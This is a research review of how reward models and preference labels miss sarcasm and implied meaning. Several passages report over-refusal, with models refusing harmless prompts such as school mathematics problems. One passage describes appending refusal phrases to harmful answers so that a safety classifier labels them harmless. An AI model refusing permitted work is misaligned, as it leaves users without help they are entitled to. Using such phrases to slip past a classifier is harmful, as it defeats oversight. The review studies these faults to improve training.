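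Despite these problems, there is some evidence that people prefer answers that respond to implied meaning. For *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages that indirectly requested information, indirectly requested guidance, or expressed feelings. They classified "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" as a request for guidance, although the words only describe a problem.

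The researchers had several language models answer the messages under two conditions. In one, the model also received a short definition of the kind of intent behind the message. In the other, it received no such help. A group of 84 people then rated 20 answers each for relevance and quality, on scales from 1 to 5. They saw one answer at a time and never compared two answers to the same message. The definition raised the ratings as follows:

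| Kind of message | Gain in relevance | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Request for guidance | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Expression of feeling | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The gain averages about 0.27 points on each scale across the three kinds of message. It was statistically significant for both relevance ($F = 16.64$) and quality ($F = 13.06$), with $p < 0.001$ for both. The differences between the three kinds were not statistically significant, so the table is weak evidence that the definitions help more with feelings than with requests for information.

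In a follow-up, 29 other people saw two answers side by side and preferred the one written with the definition in 196 of 290 choices, or 67.6 per cent. This is weak evidence about ordinary pairs, because Hota and Jokinen drew the ten pairs from those with a gap of more than two points in the earlier ratings. Everyone judged the same ten pairs, so the 290 choices are less independent than the significance test assumes.

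In the study, people rated answers modestly higher when they fit the user's intent, which is what matters for preference labels. The quality ratings are better evidence of this than the relevance ratings, because people rating relevance had to judge how well an answer matched the implied intent. People rating quality judged clarity, coherence and usefulness instead, and the average gain was almost the same. The study doesn't show that models can infer what users mean, because the researchers supplied the intent.

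People may have given the higher ratings for better organisation rather than a better grasp of intent. In the examples that Hota and Jokinen discuss, answers written with the definition were more focused and better organised, and some set out clearer steps.

The messages were also much easier to interpret than sarcasm. Most people would recognise a complaint about a crashing laptop as a request for help. Even so, when 51 other people sorted the 30 messages into the three kinds, their agreement was only 0.41 by Fleiss' kappa. Raters often miss sarcasm and see it where the writer was sincere, so their preferences probably contain less information about sarcasm than about these indirect requests.

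### Whose reading should a label record?

If a writer meant a remark one way and readers took it another, the correct label depends on what the label is for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the *extension* role, they apply the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide. In the *evidence* role, they help developers learn a fact or what a community thinks. In the *authority* role, they represent the public, and their decision gives developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree with it.

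Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels:

| Role | Who should label | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developers would | Compare them with the developers' own labels, or measure agreement | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Measure agreement | Usually a single verdict |
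| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know its views well | Don't expect agreement | Keep the share who said yes |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't expect agreement | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

Coyne places InstructGPT under the "extension" role and Anthropic's 2022 dataset under the "evidence" role, and finds that projects often mix incompatible roles. A rater asked to judge whether an answer is "harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, her own view or a guess about what most people think. Different raters will then answer different questions. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why they often disagree.

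Whether a message is sarcastic depends on what the writer meant. Suppose ten raters judge the user's thanks for the broken spreadsheet, and only three know that the file still won't open. Those three call the message sarcastic and the other seven call it sincere. The 30 per cent figure measures how many raters knew about the file, not how sarcastic the message is. A majority vote would produce the wrong label. The developer should rely on the three who know the context or, better, ask the user.

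Offence depends much more on the audience. If three in ten readers find a joke offensive, neither the writer's good intentions nor the other seven readers' laughter makes them wrong about their own reaction. A label that records the 30 per cent describes the joke better than a majority label of "not offensive". Coyne adds that if developers treat harm as a fact to discover, they need raters from many groups, because the people at risk are often best placed to foresee the harm. A proportional sample could include very few members of the group that a joke targets.

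A developer might also ask whether a chatbot should be able to tell the joke. That is a decision about what to allow, so a representative panel could make it under the authority role. The panel could say no even if most of its members weren't offended.

Neither the speaker's intention nor the audience's reaction is quite enough to identify a veiled insult, so developers can use Camp's standard of whether a reasonable hearer would take the remark as an insult. This is stricter than asking whether anyone took offence, since a listener can hear an insult where no reasonable person would.

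Developers may need both kinds of judgement within one conversation. To label the user's "Great, thanks, very helpful", a rater has to work out what the user meant. If the chatbot answers, "Perhaps a colleague could explain it to you slowly," the rater has to judge how the user would reasonably take it. Coyne recommends splitting such judgements into separate questions and choosing the raters and checks for each question. A single preference between two replies combines the judgements, so a developer can't recover either one from it.

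## How does a reward model come to favour literal readings?

A reward model can learn to score a literal reply above one that responds to what the speaker meant in two ways. If many raters miss the irony in a message, they will label the literal reply as better. Even when raters catch the irony and label accurately, a model that relies on wording can learn to prefer the literal reply if ironic messages are rare. Researchers have measured related errors in reward models, chat models and safety classifiers, though mostly with features other than irony.

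### From votes to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, give the version for language models. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two answers, and $r$ for the score. The probability that a rater prefers the first answer is:

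$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point means 73 per cent, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. In training, developers adjust the model to reduce a loss, which for each label is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\,-\,r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

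If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13.

When raters disagree, the same answer is the chosen one in some labels and the rejected one in others. Suppose a share $p$ of the raters choose the first answer, and let $d$ be its lead in score. The average loss is then:

$$p\,\log(1+e^{-d}) + (1-p)\,\log(1+e^{d})$$

The loss is lowest when $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the lead at which the model's predicted probability equals $p$. A well-trained reward model therefore reproduces the raters' votes, whether or not those votes match what the user meant.

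### When raters miss the irony

Take the sarcastic thanks for the broken spreadsheet and two possible replies, an apology and a cheerful "You're welcome!" In this invented example, raters who see the irony choose the apology 90 per cent of the time, and raters who miss it choose the cheerful reply 90 per cent of the time. If a share $m$ of the raters miss it, the apology wins with probability:

$$p = 0.9(1-m) + 0.1m = 0.9 - 0.8m$$

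| Share of raters who miss the irony | Votes for the apology | Apology's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 42% | −0.32 |

The second row resembles what happened in iSarcasm, where the raters' majority vote missed 30 per cent of the intended sarcasm. Those raters saw isolated tweets, so raters who can read the whole conversation about the spreadsheet should do better.

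More labels don't correct an error that most raters share. They give the model a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. If 60 per cent of raters miss the irony, the apology has a small chance of winning most of 100 votes by luck, and practically no chance of winning most of 10,000.

A majority vote makes things worse in this case. If three independent raters judge each pair, the apology wins 38 per cent of majority verdicts, compared with 42 per cent of individual votes. If only 30 per cent of raters miss the irony, voting helps, and the apology's share rises from 66 to 73 per cent.

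Training the chat model then widens small gaps in reward. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point. In theory, the best chat model under this penalty has its starting odds of giving the apology rather than the cheerful reply multiplied by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the apology's lead in reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the apology trails by 0.32, those odds fall by a factor of about 25. A model that began by giving the two replies equally often would end up apologising about 4 per cent of the time, although the apology received 42 per cent of the votes. If the apology led by 0.66, the model would apologise almost every time. Actual training usually stops short of this optimum but pushes in the same direction, so a small change in the votes can greatly change how often the model apologises if it moves the apology's share across one half.

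### When irony is rare

Suppose now that every rater recognises the irony, but 95 per cent of the messages with this wording come from users whose file opened. For those sincere messages, raters choose the cheerful reply 90 per cent of the time. Over all the messages, the apology's share of the votes is:

$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.14$$

A reward model that is given only the wording will score the apology 1.82 lower than the literal reply. This is a much stronger preference for the literal reply than the one in the last row of the table, even though no rater has misread anything.

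A reward model can do better if its training data include the earlier conversation, because it can then learn to favour a different reply when a user's thanks follow a broken file. Using the context would lower the average loss on these messages from 0.405 to 0.325, so training would push the model somewhat towards learning the distinction. If only 1 per cent of the messages were ironic, the reduction would shrink from 0.080 to 0.017, and the push would be weaker.

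The two problems need different remedies. A developer whose data contain too little irony can collect more ironic messages with their context and have the same raters label them. If the raters miss the irony, the developer has to give them more context or find other raters.

### Preferences that a reward model failed to learn

Reward models also fail to reproduce some of the preferences in their own training data. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The later version was trained on several datasets, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which the earlier version hadn't seen. The earlier version agreed with the raters on 57 per cent of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's data, and the later one on 74 per cent. The later version still gave the rejected answer the higher score in 26 per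 cent of the pairs, including 8 per cent that the earlier version had ordered correctly.

To see whether the model or the labels were at fault, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. Its choice matched the raters' on 86 per cent of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ordered correctly, but on only 34 per cent of those that both had ordered wrongly. It rated the two answers equal in 73 per cent of all pairs, so these rates must describe the other 27 per cent. The researchers conclude that noisy labels are partly responsible for the reward model's failures.

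That is plausible, because many of the preferred "harmless" answers in this dataset are harmful. But the result would look the same if the raters had noticed a veiled insult that both models missed. Two language models can share a literal reading, so their agreement is weak evidence against the raters. Having new people read those pairs could help separate careless labels from meanings the models missed.

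In another test, they had a language model rewrite a sample of the texts in a different tone while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74 to 71 per cent. Of the features they tracked, only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13 per cent when the preferred text became less positive, and by 12 per cent when the rejected text became more positive. This small effect would favour a cheerful "You're welcome!" over an apology.

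### Style against substance

When raters disagree about a message, the two replies end up with similar scores, and unrelated features can decide which one scores higher. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this model predicts that 54 per cent of raters would prefer the longer false answer to the correct one.

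Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this effect. For each prompt, they wrote a right and a wrong answer, each in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. They compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. Of the nearly 40 reward models they tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B did best on average. It scored the right answer higher in 89.0 per cent of comparisons when that answer had the more elaborate style, and in 74.7 per cent when the styles matched. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, it did so in 46.6 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

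A literal reply to the sarcastic user could benefit in the same way. A long, neatly formatted list of spreadsheet tips might outscore a short apology that asks for the error message, even if most raters would have chosen the apology.

People may favour elaborate answers just as much as reward models do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the choices of four reward models.

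The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. People mildly disliked the exaggerated features (an average correlation of −0.12 with their preferences, on a scale from −1 to 1), but a strong reward model tended to favour them (+0.36). Disagreement was most common for jargon and vagueness, at over 50 per cent, and least common for lists, which people also liked.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in the preference data that all four models had learned from. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. This slight preference is worth about 0.18 points in the Bradley-Terry formula, but if two answers are otherwise equal, a model that gives jargon 0.18 extra points will rank the answer with jargon first every time. Similarly, the 42 per cent of votes for the apology have no effect on which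 reply ranks first. This can explain how a weak preference among raters becomes a strong one in a model, but not why the model rewarded features that people disliked in the rewritten pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on additional pairs, which ranked the answer raters had originally chosen above a version of the rejected answer with one feature exaggerated. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for excessive agreement. Training a model to avoid a feature can therefore overcorrect. Similarly, if a developer added only examples of ironic thanks, the resulting model could apologise to satisfied users.

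### Alarming words in harmless requests

Common reward-model benchmarks come closest to testing for literal readings when they check for over-refusal. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote a set of prompts called XSTest for this purpose. It includes safe requests with alarming words, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, as well as harmful requests. RewardBench, a benchmark by Lambert and colleagues, uses 250 safe and 154 harmful prompts from XSTest. For each prompt, a reward model scores one answer that complies and one that refuses, and passes if it scores the appropriate one higher.

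The models in RewardBench erred in opposite directions. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, then the best model overall, was right on 87.2 per cent of the safe prompts and all of the harmful ones. UltraRM-13B was right on 94.8 per cent of the safe prompts but only 66.2 per cent of the harmful ones, where it often rewarded compliance instead of refusal. Lambert and colleagues also used a chat model, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, as a reward model by comparing its answer probabilities. It was right on 80.5 per cent of the harmful prompts but only 41.6 per cent of the safe ones, because it ranked the refusal first for most of them.

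Liu and colleagues later ran a similar test in RM-Bench, with safe prompts from XSTest and harmful ones from XSTest and other collections. When both answers had the same style, the Skywork model chose the right one for 93.4 per cent of the safe prompts and 98.8 per cent of the harmful ones, so by late 2024 alarming words of this kind rarely led a good reward model to choose the wrong answer.

RM-Bench also shows how much depends on the training data. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models from one research project, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset. With matching styles, the results were:

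| Training data | Safe prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | 67.3% | 90.1% |
| Nectar | 66.2% | 88.2% |
| Stack Exchange | 89.2% | 49.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 76.9% | 45.5% |

The model trained on Anthropic's data, which contains many deliberate provocations, tended to score refusals higher. It was right on only 44 per cent of the safe prompts when the refusal also had the more elaborate style. The model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users compare chatbots, scored harmful answers above refusals more than half the time. The models were otherwise alike, so the data most likely caused the difference.

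However, good results on XSTest are weak evidence that a model understands irony. The video game request is difficult because one word is ambiguous, and the words "video game" in the same sentence resolve the ambiguity. The user means exactly what the sentence says. The sarcastic thanks for the broken spreadsheet contain no such clue to the user's meaning.

Another part of RewardBench comes closer to testing for misread messages, using pairs in which the rejected answer looks good but responds to a slightly different instruction. A literal reply to sarcasm has the same fault, since it would be a good answer to a sincere message. Starling-RM-34B preferred the better answer in 91.0 per cent of ordinary pairs from the same source but in only 31.3 per cent of these. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B fell from 93.0 to 67.9 per cent. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but such large drops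 show that overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness in matching answers to requests.

Neither RewardBench nor RM-Bench has a category for irony. A direct test could put the user message "Great, thanks, very helpful" in two conversations, one where the file has opened and one where it hasn't, and have the reward model score the same two replies in each. The model should score the cheerful reply higher in the first conversation and the apology higher in the second. A model that ignores what happened to the file would rank the replies the same way both times and get exactly half of the cases right.

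### Accurate labels that teach the wrong rule

The best evidence that accurate labels can teach a misleading rule comes from safety training, although it involves chat models and classifiers rather than reward models. To train a chat model to refuse, developers pair harmful requests with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, point out that harmful requests also contain harmless material. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video may include the words "Can you help me" and mention creating a video. The model can learn to associate those parts with refusal too, even though refusing the whole request was correct.

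Xue and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep everything else. One version of Llama 3 refused 3.6 per cent of these harmless rewrites before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When harmless examples carried four-fifths of the weight in training, it still refused 71 per cent. It refused fewer of the rewrites that kept less of the original request, including 45 per cent of the loosest ones, which suggests that it refused the rewrites because they resembled the training requests.

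To fix this, they trained models on the harmless rewrites, paired with helpful answers. For the Llama 3 model, 248 such examples worked better than about 22,000 general ones. Refusals of ordinary user questions fell from 57 to 21 per cent, and refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96 to 1 per cent. The model still refused 59 per cent of a set of harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, down from nearly all. But it also complied with 8.0 per cent of harmful requests in one benchmark, up from 1.4 per cent. A chatbot that refuses 96 per cent of school mathematics problems would be useless, so this training was much cruder than commercial safety training, and the effects would probably not be the same size in commercial models.

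Single words can also affect refusal. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open chat models on harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse. Replacing one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little influence on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points. Language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning, so some replacements may have made a request clearer or milder. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of replacement is hard to explain unless the models were reacting partly to the choice of word.

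In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated sexual, abusive or violent word to the end of harmless prompts that one model almost never refused. These words raised refusals by 37 points more than neutral words did. In nearly all its refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. This is weaker evidence of a reaction to surface wording, because a model that mistakes a slur for part of the task may have a reason to refuse it. Zhang and colleagues also say they have not shown that safety training causes this sensitivity.

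Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced a misleading rule learned by safety classifiers to a gap in WildGuardMix, a dataset for training classifiers to judge chatbots' answers. The dataset contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "harmless". The labels may all be correct, since a plain refusal does no harm. But the data include no harmful answers that also contain a refusal, so a classifier can do well in training by treating the language of refusal as proof that an answer is safe. A preference dataset in which almost every "thanks" is sincere has a similar gap, so a reward model can do well on it by treating thanks as proof of satisfaction.

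Feng and colleagues changed harmful answers only by adding short refusal phrases. At least one of three phrases changed the verdict of WildGuard, a classifier trained on this dataset, from harmful to harmless for 38 per cent of the answers. Unrelated sentences did so for less than 1 per cent. Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe answers, including explanations and offers of other help, changed their verdicts for only 5 or 6 per cent, about as often as with unrelated sentences. The classifiers also differed in other ways, so the variety may not be what protected them.

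The rule could be at least partly separated from the classifiers' useful knowledge. Feng and colleagues found a small set of internal components associated with the rule in seven classifiers and suppressed them without retraining. The average share of harmful answers that the classifiers missed because of an added refusal phrase fell from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent, and the classifiers still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before.

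## Does preference training improve a model's grasp of implied meaning?

Chat models usually explain implied meaning better after preference training, at least when another language model grades the explanations. This is weak evidence about human feedback, because the preference labels in the main study came from a language model rather than from people. The tests also ask the model directly what a speaker means, so they don't show whether it would reply well to a user who sarcastically writes "Great, thanks, very helpful" about a broken file.

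### An early test with closed models

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, built a test from 600 short exchanges in which the answer implies yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he says, "I have to work." The researchers gave each model two versions of the exchange, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes". The model was right if it gave the first version the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and people averaged 86.2 per cent. Without any worked examples in the prompt, the models scored as follows:

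| Kind of model | Score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 51–61% |
| Fine-tuned on dialogue | 53% |
| Fine-tuned with one instruction for each dataset | 56–61% |
| Fine-tuned with a separate instruction for each example | 60–82% |

The lowest score in the last group, 60 per cent, came from a model made by the company Cohere. It rose to 73 per cent when the prompt contained one worked example. Such examples helped just as much when the researchers filled in their yes-or-no answers at random, so they probably showed the model the answer format rather than how to interpret people. GPT-4 scored highest, at 82 per cent, and reached 86.5 per cent, about the human average, when the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning.

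The companies behind the best group had not published exactly how they trained their models. Ruis and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't be certain whether OpenAI's models had gained from supervised fine-tuning, preference training or something else. Their best evidence comes from a Cohere model with 52 billion parameters and a version of it that Cohere had fine-tuned. With five worked examples, the original scored 65.1 per cent and the fine-tuned version 75.4 per cent. The later training clearly helped, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference labels.

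### Comparing the stages of training

Some developers of open models release a copy from each stage of training, so the stages can be compared directly. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, tested 22 such copies on their AltPrag dataset. Eighteen came from six models, each in three versions: pretrained, fine-tuned, and trained further with DPO. The other four were pretrained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

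Each item in AltPrag contains a remark and two possible replies that say roughly the same thing in different ways. In one, a colleague asks, "Are you going to the gym?" The first reply is "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," and the second is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker means by one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other.

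GPT-4o wrote 1,298 of these items, together with reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked them and kept the 650 that all three approved. They then swapped the two replies in each item, so that the model had to explain both, which doubled the total to 1,300. GPT-4.1 compared the models' explanations in pairs and chose the one that better matched the reference. The later version won this often:

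| Model | Fine-tuned against pretrained | DPO against fine-tuned | DPO against pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% | 90.1% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% | 85.8% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning in all six models, though only slightly in OLMoE. Yu and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning also helps across model families and sizes, but OLMo-2 32B is an exception. Its fine-tuned version lost to the pretrained one by 43 to 57 per cent. Its DPO version beat the fine-tuned one by 92 to 8 and the pretrained one by 86 to 14.

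In a separate test, GPT-4.1 scored each explanation out of ten. Pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and the DPO versions generally got 8 or more.

### Better understanding or fuller answers?

Some of these wins have little to do with implied meaning. In one item, a nervous man about to make his first jump says he is sure his parachute won't open, and the instructor replies that they have double-checked it and he is in safe hands. The fine-tuned and DPO versions of a Llama model both correctly explained that the instructor wanted to reassure the man. The DPO version's explanation was about 70 per cent longer and also discussed the other reply, a joke. GPT-4.1 preferred it because it mentioned professionalism as well as reassurance.

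Yu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to judge content and ignore format, but they describe no control for length. They compared its verdicts with those of two trained annotators on 50 pairs of explanations from fine-tuned and DPO models, and found good agreement (kappa = 0.73). The gain is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model judge, but it could still reflect a preference for fuller answers, which people often share.

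The items also test implied meaning unevenly. The instructor's reply is sincere, like the first reply about the gym. Another item reuses the scene in which a teacher says of a pupil with poor entrance results, "This one is really sharp," but AltPrag tests models only on the principal's reply that the pupil will fit in with some guidance. A pretrained Llama model scored ten out of ten for calling this reply optimistic, though it never mentioned the teacher's sarcasm.

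Other items do reveal literal readings. When a guest arrives two hours late for dinner and jokes about being "fashionably late", the pretrained OLMo-2 7B interpreted the joke as an expression of gratitude. GPT-4.1 scored this interpretation five out of ten. The dataset doesn't label irony, humour and indirect requests separately, so it's impossible to tell from the win rates how much of the improvement came from items like this one.

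A model's style can't affect its score on a test with fixed answers. Yu and colleagues repeated the yes-or-no test on newer pretrained models, and the three OLMo-2 models scored between 70.5 and 75.5 per cent. In 2022, GPT-3 had scored 57.7 per cent before fine-tuning, and an early fine-tuned OpenAI model had scored 72.3. With pretraining alone, a small open model now does about as well on this test as that fine-tuned model did. But the researchers don't report scores on this test for the fine-tuned and DPO versions, which would have shown whether preference training still helps when the model only has to choose between yes and no.

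### Whose preferences were they?

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes the preference data used to train the Llama models in this comparison. The developers, at the Allen Institute for AI, collected four answers to each prompt from different language models. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers used the answer with the highest average score as the preferred one and randomly chose the rejected one from those with lower averages.

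For the 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o's scores determined the labels on 251,519 of the 271,409 pairs, or 93 per cent. The developers made the other 7 per cent by having GPT-4o relax one requirement in an instruction, so that an answer to the relaxed version would violate the original instruction. For the 70-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o's scores determined all 334,302 labels. Neither list of datasets includes preferences collected from people.

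Yu and colleagues report that the OLMo-2 models used data from the same project. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) likewise describes a synthetic pipeline with answers from more than a dozen outside models. The gains from DPO are therefore evidence about feedback from a language model. They can't show that human raters noticed implied meaning, or that a chat model learned it from those raters.

The same data also cast doubt on the size of the gains. The DPO models learned which answers to prefer from GPT-4o's scores, and GPT-4o also wrote AltPrag's reference explanations. The judge, GPT-4.1, came from the same company. A model trained to give answers that GPT-4o scores highly could move closer to the references in wording and emphasis without understanding speakers any better. References written by people and a judge from another developer would make the test fairer.

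Developers of open models had reasons for using model judges. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each of 14 preference datasets. Training on synthetic datasets generally gave better results than training on those labelled by people, especially on truthfulness. *Tulu 3* took prompts from existing datasets, replaced the answers and labels with new ones from its own pipeline, and got better average results. Its benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction-following and safety, so a dataset could lose information about irony without lowering the average.

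Lambert notes that most popular datasets for methods such as DPO now consist of ratings by language models. Olmo 3, a later model from the same institute, continues this pattern. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Olmo 3's DPO data as 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, another 125,000 built with a heuristic, and 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations. To measure what human feedback adds, researchers would have to train two copies of one fine-tuned model on the same pairs of answers, one with people's labels and the other with a language model's.

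### A promised free lunch

In 2024, Shengguang Wu and colleagues argued that preference tuning could improve a model's handling of implied meaning with almost no loss of general performance. They used a form of DPO that adjusts only some of a model's layers. In their strongest setting, they trained on SocialIQA, a human-labelled set of questions about social situations. Yu and colleagues quote Wu's phrase "near-free lunch" and take the AltPrag results as support for the claim.

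Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, reran this method as a point of comparison for a self-training method of their own. They applied it to two Qwen3 models that could already follow instructions. PragMega is a set of questions about several kinds of implied meaning, and the figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which estimate how much a score would vary with a different sample of questions:

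| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PragMega | 73.4% ± 3.3 | 67.5% ± 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, yes-or-no test | 80.3% ± 1.6 | 80.0% ± 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AltPrag (out of 10) | 7.24 ± 0.05 | 7.24 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B, PragMega | 81.7% ± 3.0 | 77.5% ± 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, yes-or-no test | 82.7% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, AltPrag (out of 10) | 7.78 ± 0.05 | 7.71 ± 0.05 |

The fall of 5.9 points on PragMega looks serious, but the test is small. The percentages fit a set of 169 questions, of which the smaller model got 124 right before the training and 114 after it. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

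$$\sqrt{3.33^2 + 3.58^2} \approx 4.9$$

The fall is then about 1.2 standard errors, which chance alone could easily produce. But both versions answered the same questions, so it matters which answers changed. Losing ten right answers and gaining none would be strong evidence of harm, but losing 30 and gaining 20 would not. The larger model's score fell by less than one standard error.

The rerun is better evidence that the method didn't help these models than that it hurt them. Scores barely moved on the 600-question yes-or-no test. The rerun also differs from the earlier work because Park and colleagues added written reasoning to the training answers, and they generated that reasoning by showing the model the correct answer first. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. The larger Qwen3 model had little room to improve, because it started within five points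 of the human averages, which are about 86 per cent on both PragMega and the yes-or-no test. The smaller one started 13 points below the human average on PragMega, so lack of room can't explain its result there.

Unlike the AltPrag comparison, this one used human labels. But those labels mark the right answer to a question about a social situation, whereas raters in ordinary preference training choose between two replies to a user. The failure to improve is therefore only indirect evidence about the kind of human feedback used to train chatbots.

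### Where literal readings remain

Instruction-trained models can still take indirect remarks at face value, particularly when the meaning depends on local custom. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, with between 8 and 111 billion parameters, on 578 newly written items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In a Punjabi item, an aunt greets a late arrival by announcing that the VIP has come and the programme can start. All five models took this as a sincere welcome. In Hindi, a standard way to politely decline an invitation is to say roughly "Let's see, I'll try." Several models took this to mean that the speaker planned to come.

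One part of the test gave models a statement and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the statement supported the conclusion (entailment), contradicted it or did neither. For example, a teacher might use a common Hindi exaggeration and tell a pupil that he has conquered a fort by passing an exam. A literal reader would accept the conclusion that he has won a real fort. When the right answer was contradiction, the models chose entailment 53.8 per cent of the time and contradiction 23.1 per cent.

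Some of this may be a general habit of answering "entailment". The models chose that answer more often when it was correct, 78.8 per cent of the time, so they weren't ignoring the meaning altogether. The multiple-choice items provide separate evidence, because Singh and colleagues included a literal reading among the wrong options. On items where they could clearly identify that reading, it made up 59.1 per cent of the models' wrong answers. Chance would give 33.3 per cent if all the wrong options were equally likely to be chosen, which they may not have been.

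Some errors may also have come from unfamiliar phrases or the script rather than from literal interpretation. A model that has never seen a Tamil farewell formula can't work out its meaning from the words, however good it is at inference. The models also read the items in Latin letters, as many people in India type. In a separate check on the multiple-choice items, they scored 76.5 per cent in the native scripts and 70.6 per cent in Latin letters. The study tested only finished models, so it can't show whether preference training had reduced their literal errors or added to them.

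*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested stronger commercial models in English, and the errors it describes are mostly of the opposite kind. Each item gives an ordinary question, the situation in which it is asked, and five things the speaker might be implying. In one, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose a veiled insult, "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

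On 400 difficult items, OpenAI's o3 did best of the models, with 67 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65 per cent, and GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o both scored 62. (The paper's introduction gives 76 per cent for GPT-4o, which doesn't match its results table.) People averaged 88 per cent.

Arai and Ren's choice of items widens this gap. They kept only items on which at least four of five annotators agreed, then scored people against that shared answer, so the human average could hardly have been below 80 per cent. They also chose the difficult items partly because people had disagreed with a model about them. On the full set, GPT-4o scored 82 per cent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to the best chatbots of late 2026.

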